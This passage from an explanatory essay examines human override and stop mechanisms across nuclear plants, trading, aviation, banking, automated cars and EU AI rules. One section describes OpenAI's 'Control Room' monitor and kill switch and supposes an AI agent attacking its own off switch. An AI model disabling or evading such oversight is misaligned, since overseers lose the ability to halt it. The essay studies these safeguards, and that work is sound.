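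In the operators' defence, their instruments misled them and they followed their training. People also ended the leak, more than two hours after it began, by closing a backup valve. A ban on all intervention would have prevented that too. A useful limit would have let operators add water freely but reduce the flow only under strict conditions. Soon after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed a limit of this kind on similar reactors. Operators had to leave the emergency pumps on for at least 20 minutes, and until the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point, unless another cooling system had taken over.

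The limit could have been based on an earlier event. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

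Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022 allows a direct comparison between limits that people could override and limits they could not. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, hard blocks, which the trader could not override, rejected $255 billion of the basket. The remaining controls only produced warnings, and the trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 of them without having to scroll through them all. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times what the trader had intended, before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

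Citigroup could have restricted the trader's power to dismiss the warnings, which let the damage happen, and kept the power to cancel the order, which limited the damage. A hard block on the whole basket would have done the bank little harm, since a bank has no legitimate reason to sell $444 billion of shares through one trader in a day.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots should be able to exceed a safety limit. In normal operation, the flight computers on modern Airbus aircraft prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, slowing the aircraft until it stalls, or turning or climbing so sharply that the force on it exceeds 2.5 times gravity. Pulling harder does not override these limits. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn once the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by using extra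 force.

Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite China Airlines flight 006. In February 1985 this Boeing 747, an older design without either system, lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at about 9,500 feet, and forces on the aircraft reached 5.1 times gravity, about twice the Airbus limit of 2.5. It was badly damaged, but everyone survived. The crew might not have recovered in time if a computer had enforced that limit. But the aircraft rolled over because the captain was focused on its speed and did not correct the growing bank, so a hard limit on bank angle might well have prevented the dive.

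Hard limits are dangerous when the computer enforcing them receives false information. On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying to Perth in October 2008, a faulty unit sent the flight computers wrong readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed its nose down. The captain pulled back on his control stick the first time, but said this initially seemed to have no effect. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost about 4,000 feet near Bilbao after two frozen sensors caused a similar problem. Its crew consulted engineers on the ground, then switched off some of the air data equipment, which disabled the stall protection and restored normal control.

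These accidents show that both designs can fail, but not which one fails less often. Fatal accidents are rare, and the two makers' aircraft also differ in their cockpits, ages and crew training. Airbus's published statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before it, which supports having some protection. But the newest generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787 as well as Airbus aircraft, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max do not show which design is safer either, because the system that repeatedly pushed the nose down was not a limit on what the pilots could do.

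Airbus pilots can also escape the limits, as the Lufthansa crew did, so the two approaches are closer in practice than they first appear. But an Airbus pilot has to know which equipment to switch off, whereas a Boeing pilot only has to push harder. Boeing's method is therefore better when the computer is wrong and there are only seconds to act, but Airbus's is better when the pilot is wrong and acting on instinct. Nobody has the figures to show which happens more often in the rare cases where the difference matters.

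### Floors and caps on the algorithm

People can also set limits for the algorithm in advance, which apply even if no one notices a problem. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out when such a limit helps. In their example, software recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and has decided never to charge more than $5.00, so the price becomes $5.00. The manager would follow any recommendation below $5.00.

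Let *A* be the algorithm's price, *H* the manager's cap and ℓ(*x*) the loss from charging *x* instead of the best possible price. The average benefit of the cap is

E[(ℓ(A) − ℓ(H)) × 1(H ≤ A)],

where the last term equals 1 when the cap applies and 0 when it does not. The cap helps if this average is above zero. In other words, the manager only has to do better than the algorithm in the cases where the cap changes the price. The table works through the example, taking the loss as the square of the error in cents.

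| Best price | Loss at $5.10 | Loss at $5.00 | Effect of the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.90 | 400 | 100 | Helps |
| $5.03 | 49 | 9 | Helps |
| $5.05 | 25 | 25 | None |
| $5.10 | 0 | 100 | Harms |

A cap can therefore be too low and still help, as it does when the best price is $5.03. If the best price is either $4.90 or $5.10, the cap is worth having when the chance of $4.90 is more than 25 percent.

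With plenty of reliable data, however, a cap rarely helps. Suppose the algorithm estimates the best price by averaging *n* observations, each with a standard deviation of σ. A cap that does not depend on the same data is sure to help on average if its mean squared error in the cases where it is too low is at most σ²/(2*n*). If σ is 20 cents, the cap can typically be about 7 cents too low with 4 observations, but only about 0.14 cents too low with 10,000, and few managers know the right price that precisely.

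More data do not help an algorithm that has learned the wrong relationship between price and sales. Chen and colleagues describe a pricing algorithm that has no information about a competitor. Suppose a station sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If the two have always changed their prices together, sales in the algorithm's data fall by only one unit for each $1 increase, and it recommends $5.00. If the rival now charges $3.33, the station earns about $16.70 at the recommended price but about $22.20 if it matches its rival. A manager who knows only the rival's price would raise revenue by a third by matching it.

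Faulty records give the manager a similar advantage. If 5 percent of past prices are $2 too high, the algorithm's estimate will be 10 cents too high however many records it has. If the true best price is never above $5.00, Chen and colleagues' result implies that any cap of $4.90 or more will leave the estimate at least as accurate as before. The worse the algorithm's bias, the less precise the cap needs to be. This helps in unstable conditions, but the best price may then also rise above anything the manager has seen. During a sudden fuel shortage, an estimate of $5.10 could already be too low, and a cap below that would increase the error.

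Wide limits avoid most of this difficulty because they apply only to absurd outputs. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million, and others that priced thousands of products at one penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A floor at half the usual price would have prevented most of the losses from the penny prices. The textbook error was harder to prevent because two sellers' algorithms each set their price as a multiple of the other's, which raised the price by about 27 percent in each round. A fixed cap of $1,000 would have worked, but a rule against raising a price by more than 50 percent at a time would never have applied.

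### Limits on the operator

An organisation can also let operators change the algorithm's output slightly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' percentile ranks and gave them an algorithm to help. Some had to choose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own. Others, if they chose the algorithm, could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. According to Behavioral Scientist, people who could make adjustments were more likely to use the algorithm. Those who adjusted its forecasts did worse than the algorithm alone, but better than those who relied entirely on their own judgment. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether people accepted the algorithm.

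Allowing only small adjustments therefore prevents large human errors and makes people less likely to reject a good algorithm. This helps in stable conditions but is almost useless in a crisis. When the virus reduced the true chance of sepsis from 40 to 13 percent in the earlier hospital example, a nurse who could change the estimate by 2 percentage points could have lowered it only to 38 percent. Behavioral Scientist also asks whether a stop button in a self-driving car would have to be connected to anything. A fake button might reassure passengers on ordinary journeys, but it would not stop the car when they needed it to.

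Requiring a second person's consent prevents mistakes that one person would make alone. The operator in the earlier example caught 80 percent of failures and wrongly overrode 2 percent of sound decisions. If two such people judge independently and both must agree, they catch 64 percent of failures but wrongly override only 0.04 percent of sound decisions. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, and a correct override does 10 times as much good as a wrong one does harm, requiring agreement turns a net loss of about 12 units per 1,000 cases into a net gain of about 6. But two people with the same training may not judge independently. The people in the control room at Three Mile Island shared the mistaken belief that the system held too much water. Getting consent also takes time, so it suits a decision to sell a company's investments better than a decision to brake a car.

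Operators who must record their reasons have to think about what they are doing, and their employer can later check how often those reasons proved right. If Citigroup had required its trader to type in the total value of the basket and explain it, the mistake would probably have been obvious. The requirement is less useful if people can choose a stock phrase from a menu. In an emergency, the explanation has to come afterwards.

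An expiry time guards against people forgetting that they have overridden a system. On the first American space flight, Alan Shepard tested the manual controls and then forgot to turn them off when he reactivated the automatic ones, which wasted fuel. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) recommends interventions that end by themselves after a set time or event. For example, a driver could pause an automatic parking system while small children walk past, and the car would then finish parking. An emergency stop would end the process altogether. Herrmann also includes temporary changes that let operators learn about a system. An engineer who doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail might keep a spare ready and let the old pump run to see whether the warning was right.

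An override should expire automatically only if that leaves the system in the safer state. At Three Mile Island, if the emergency pumps had returned to full power every ten minutes unless someone intervened again, the operators would have had to reconsider several times before the core began to overheat. But if Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts had expired after a week, the faulty alerts would have returned in the middle of the pandemic. The hospital would have needed a reminder to review the decision instead.

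Some organisations might prefer to give more power to operators with better records. A good record is a reasonable basis for allowing somewhat larger adjustments, but a weak one for removing limits. Even the bail judges' records were too noisy to determine who should get more power, and most operators override far less often than judges make decisions. If an operator has been right in 7 of 10 overrides, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. Success in ordinary cases may also be a poor guide to how someone will act in an unprecedented one.

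### Stop switches

An operator can stop a system without knowing how to run it better or, as the Knight Capital case showed, what has gone wrong with it. A stop switch also gives a careless or dishonest operator less power, because they can't use it to place a reckless bet.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a stop switch for the company's research, a central system that tracks every job in which a model runs and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) explains how it works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A second model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the danger. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests access to the model, the software checks its permission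 and refuses. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which comes from storing recent permissions.

Thirty-five seconds would be quick for a human response, but Knight Capital's old code, which made about 1,500 trades a second, could make more than 50,000 in that time. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a file to an outside computer.

If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. An AI agent would therefore gain nothing by disabling it, which removes one of the main reasons an agent might have to attack its own off switch. But an ordinary fault in Control Room can also halt research that was going well. OpenAI can accept this because research can usually wait, and it has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline.

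Stopping an automated system is not safe when people depend on it from moment to moment. An aircraft has to keep flying, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. During the American stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, many automated trading firms paused because prices were moving so fast. Each firm's pause was prudent, but US market regulators later reported that together the pauses removed so many buyers that some shares sold for a penny. The same afternoon, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover. Unlike the firms' pauses, which left other people trying to sell with few buyers, the exchange's halt stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return.

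Systems that cannot safely stop need a simpler state to fall back on. The Lufthansa crew near Bilbao could fly their aircraft without the faulty protection. A trading firm could stop its algorithm from making new investments while people gradually sell the existing ones. Designers have to prepare such a state and operators have to practise using it, because there is little time to invent one during an emergency.

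Restarting a system can also cause harm. OpenAI describes a failure that began when an automatic safeguard paused some of the software that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all took effect at once, taking several of the systems that run the models offline and disrupting service for about 30 minutes. Before restarting a system, operators should therefore check the queued changes and cancel any that no longer apply.

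## What the rules on human override require

Most rules on human override give someone the power to intervene but do little to ensure that the person notices a problem in time or responds well. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules, but they do not apply yet. The rules for trading firms and automated cars are narrower, but they are already in force and are more specific about timing and what should happen if nobody acts.

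### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants or screens job candidates. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The table shows what the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the overseer to be able to do and what it leaves open.

| The overseer must be able to | The article does not specify |
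| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect unexpected performance | What share of failures a person should catch |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How to show that awareness reduces it |
| Interpret the output correctly | What to do when the data are unlike anything in the past |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation | How large an override can be, or who must approve it |
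| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | How quickly it must stop, or what state is safe |

The overseer can reject the system's output without proving it wrong, which is useful when a danger is unprecedented. But the article requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it governs how suppliers build systems more than how employers run them. It would probably allow a hospital to let any doctor ignore a sepsis alert but only a committee switch the alerts off. *Human oversight*, an online guide to the Act, notes that a separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need.

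A supplier could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias even if nobody has tested whether operators notice failures. A regulator could object that such a system does not allow effective oversight, but the article doesn't specify what share of failures operators must notice or how quickly they must respond.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of suspects, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 5 percent of true ones. If they judge independently, together they stop 96 percent of false matches and lose almost 10 percent of true ones. Because either reviewer can block a match, adding the second makes overrides more common, whereas requiring both to agree on an override would make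 them rarer. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are some of the main uses of the technology, and the requirement does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance. The same law weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

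If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, Article 14 covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without meeting the requirement. The exemption applies even after distribution shift, and it gives the bank a reason to put off redesigning a model that no longer fits its customers.

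### Cancelling orders and halting markets

Ordinary trading algorithms are not on the Act's high-risk list, but they have had stricter rules since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order at once, though the firm does not need one button for all its systems.

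Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or stop a faulty algorithm from sending new orders. Knight Capital's old code would have kept trading after a cancellation unless someone had also disconnected it. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and to plan how to manage the orders and investments it leaves behind.

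Firms must also have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight Capital's rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a firm could make 7,500 trades before anyone was alerted. The regulation relies on automatic limits for a faster response. Firms must block orders that are unusually large or far from the normal price, and must disable a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times. If the limit were 200 repetitions, code trading at Knight's rate would reach it in less than a seventh of a second. The strategy then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

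By law, a firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. These requirements would have slowed down the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings at once, but they would also slow down a trader who had correctly seen that the usual limits no longer made sense.

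The regulation's stress tests are less convincing as preparation for the unknown. Once a year, a firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. If those months were quiet, the test will be easy. A firm that received 1 million messages on its busiest day would have to test for 2 million, and might learn nothing about how its systems would handle 5 million in a crisis.

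Under European Union rules, an exchange must be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its orders in certain cases, such as when a technical problem prevents the member from cancelling them itself. The exchange must also have a mechanism that can automatically halt or restrict trading at any time during trading hours. It sets the thresholds that trigger this mechanism and must have a procedure for overriding them manually when orderly trading requires it.

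American exchanges halt the whole stock market together. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the SEC, the US market regulator, lists three thresholds, which are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The SEC made these rules permanent in March 2022.

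The halts trigger automatically, without anyone having to estimate how likely a crash is, and they give people time to find out what is happening. But a justified fall in prices can trigger them just as a malfunction can. The SEC lists four market-wide halts in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, when investors were reacting to the pandemic. On the first three of those days, the index closed down by more than the 7 percent that had triggered the halt. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so this does not show that they failed.

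A badly set threshold for halting trading can make a fall in prices worse. In January 2016 China introduced stock trading halts at falls of 5 and 7 percent. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold because they feared being unable to sell later.

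### The Bank of England and AI agents

Regulators wrote these trading rules for algorithms that carry out a set strategy, whereas an AI agent can devise its own. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned central bankers in the speech *Agents of change* that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. For example, if a firm's agents made 1,000 payments an hour and a person took 30 seconds to check each one, the firm would need more than eight people doing nothing else, and agents can easily make more payments than that.

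Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worried that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, to find out which features make agents act as a herd. Breeden said this work could also examine whether markets need kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse, but she announced no plan. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough.

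Danielsson and Uthemann, who used a model of AI investors to show how a crisis could start sooner, doubt that a kill switch would work as well as the authorities hope. They argue that once markets depend on AI, nobody may know how the financial system will function without it. If AI systems placed 70 of every 100 buy orders and 50 of every 100 sell orders, switching them off would leave 30 buy orders for every 50 sell orders, and prices would probably fall further. The traders who might once have taken over may also have left or lost their skills.

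Danielsson and Uthemann's objection is stronger against switching off AI than against halting trading for everyone. Switching off AI would remove only some traders, as happened in the flash crash of 2010. However, if the agents are still faulty when a halt ends, the authorities face the same choice again. They prefer emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions, because a crisis driven by AI might be over before officials could meet. But officials would have to choose those conditions without knowing what the next crisis will look like.

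Breeden's comments on cyberattacks suggest another way to make a shutdown safer. She asked whether banks need separate backup systems, or arrangements that let one bank provide another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have done since 2022. If firms that depend on AI had similar but simpler backups, the authorities could switch off the AI with less risk. Without backups, a market-wide switch might be too dangerous to use in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

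### Manual adjustments to banks' loan models

Banks already override models for dangers without a record, and they do it slowly enough for others to check the result. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, which most large banks outside the United States use, a bank must set money aside for loans it expects to go bad. A simple version of the calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share lost in a default × amount lent.

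If a bank has lent £100 million, expects 2 percent of it to default and would lose 40 percent of what defaults, it sets aside £0.8 million. If its managers think a new danger will raise defaults to 5 percent, the bank should set aside £2 million. They can add the extra £1.2 million by hand without changing the bank's model. Bankers call this an overlay or a post-model adjustment.

The pandemic made such adjustments hard to avoid. Many models predicted defaults from unemployment or economic output. British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, far more than in any period in the models' data, but the government was paying wages and banks were letting customers postpone repayments. A model could therefore predict far too many defaults in the short run and too few after the support ended. Lloyds Banking Group added £400 million at the end of 2020 because it feared that its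 economic assumptions were too optimistic. In early 2025 it added £100 million for the possible effects of American tariffs, which were also hard to predict from past loans.

Losses from the pandemic were lower than banks had feared, and in 2021 Lloyds took back about £1.2 billion more than it set aside. The adjustment may still have been reasonable, because nobody knew at the end of 2020 how quickly vaccines would work or how long the government would go on paying wages. Setting aside too much money is also easy to reverse, which makes it a good kind of override when probabilities are unknown, although it limits how much the bank can lend or pay out in the meantime.

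Supervisors accepted the adjustments but criticised how some banks made them. In a 2024 report on overlays for new risks, such as energy shortages, climate change and geopolitical conflict, the European Central Bank objected to banks that left these risks out or covered several with one general sum. Such a sum may be large enough in total and still not show which borrowers are in danger. This matters because IFRS 9 requires a bank to provide for losses over a loan's whole life, instead of only the next 12 months, once the loan has become much riskier. If higher energy prices threaten a bank's loans to glassmakers, the bank should reclassify those loans as well as add to its reserves.

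The criticism is fair where a bank can identify the borrowers at risk, but less so where nobody can yet describe the danger, because a precise allocation would then only look better founded than a general sum. But managers can misuse vague adjustments to smooth profits, by setting aside too much in a good year and releasing it in a bad one. Supervisors therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation even when an exact calculation is impossible.

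The Bank of England's rules on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The rules treat a manual adjustment to a model as a sign that the model may need repair. Banks must document why they made the adjustment, have important adjustments independently reviewed, and plan how to fix the underlying weakness. Managers can act at once on a danger the model has missed, but they cannot keep correcting the model by hand for years without scrutiny.

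### Taking over an automated car

A driver has much less time to step in than a bank. United Nations Regulation 157, which Britain, Japan and the EU countries apply, covers cars that can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The driver does not have to watch the road but must stay available to take over. The car checks for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and gives a warning if it has not found at least two kinds in the past 30 seconds. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car asks them to take over.

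The car must also ask the driver to take over when it detects that it is reaching its limits. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car must bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting this, but can start sooner if it has a serious fault.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit for this manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres to stop. Ten seconds is plenty for the average driver in the simulator studies but too short for the slowest, and no driver needs to have regained steady control by then. Because the car can stop automatically, the rule does not depend on every driver being fast enough. Stopping reduces the danger but does not remove it, since a stationary car in a motorway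 lane is itself a hazard.

Drivers can also take over without being asked, by steering, braking or accelerating. But the car may weaken or ignore these actions if it detects that they are about to cause a collision. Like the Airbus limits, this protects against a startled driver but depends on the car's sensors being right.

Most of this protection begins only when the car detects a problem. German law partly covers the failures the car misses, because it requires drivers to take over without delay not only when the car prompts them but also when they should realise from obvious circumstances that the system is no longer suitable. Yet the same law lets drivers turn their attention away from the road, so they may not notice those circumstances until it is too late.

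Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is immune from prosecution for how it drives while it is driving itself. They become responsible again when they take control or when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The car must be able to deal safely with a driver who does not respond, and the company behind the technology is responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator must oversee vehicles that have nobody ready to drive. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

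### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if the overseer cannot do the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a Canadian rule requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. A Washington State law allows some uses of facial recognition if a person meaningfully reviews the most important decisions. Green argues that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the required oversight, and that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably.

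He thinks the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly refuses benefits, and has a caseworker approve 200 of its decisions in an eight-hour day. With less than two and a half minutes for each, the caseworker will miss many errors, but the agency can still tell the public that a person checks every decision. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker, who had no say in buying the software or in the number of cases.

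Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it was untrustworthy or violated basic rights.

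His criticism applies only to people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, not to a committee that can withdraw the whole system, as Michigan's did. The proposal is also weak under uncertainty, because an agency can test whether caseworkers catch ordinary errors but cannot provide evidence about failures that have never happened. Public approval given in normal conditions may mean little after those conditions change, so the agency would need to justify the algorithm again. Even so, the proposal requires the organisation that chooses the system to justify it while the organisation can still reject it.

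Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed, because people have caught machine errors in some studies, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. They would keep human oversight but require the conditions that make it effective. They argue that three of these conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. By this test the hurried caseworker bears little blame, because people can rarely learn enough in two and a half minutes. But an employer can still dismiss someone who does not deserve blame.

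They also cite research in which the machine offers a set of possible answers and a person chooses from it. For some decisions, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. The approach is promising in stable conditions, but after a distribution shift the set may leave out the right answer, as it often did in Lee's supply-chain tests, and a person limited to that set cannot correct the mistake.

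The phrase "human in the loop" can also describe very different amounts of control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements and illustrate them with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the planner proposes one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- In endpoint action, it offers several routes and the driver picks one.
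- In involved interaction, the two work out the journey together, including when to leave and where to stop.

A person has control only if their answers can change the result. A route planner that asks twenty questions and ignores the replies gives the driver no more control than one that asks none. How the system asks also matters, because a driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions, which are enough to distinguish more than a million routes, but cannot read a list of a million routes. Chiodo and colleagues argue that European and British law overlooks these differences, so an organisation can meet a requirement for human involvement with a token arrangement.

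Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to have the most potential for safety, because each question also reveals something about what the machine is doing. That seems right when the problem is unfamiliar and there is plenty of time. It is less convincing for routine decisions, where the bail judges and Zara's managers often made results worse, or for a trading fault that must be stopped within seconds. More involvement also makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine caused a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

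Their list of failures makes the case for blaming the operator look even weaker. It covers faults in the machine, the work process, the interface, and the person, as well as outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. At Knight Capital, more than one kind of fault contributed to the loss. Closer attention by one employee might have helped, but the firm could have prevented the loss at several earlier points.

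Chiodo and colleagues also note that standard designs for human involvement usually require a person to correct the machine's answer rather than abandon the task, and that correcting it can take as much skill as the machine has. Trivial monitoring gives the least control of the three arrangements, but under Knightian uncertainty it may be the one an ordinary operator can use well, provided that the system can stop safely and nobody punishes the operator for a false alarm.
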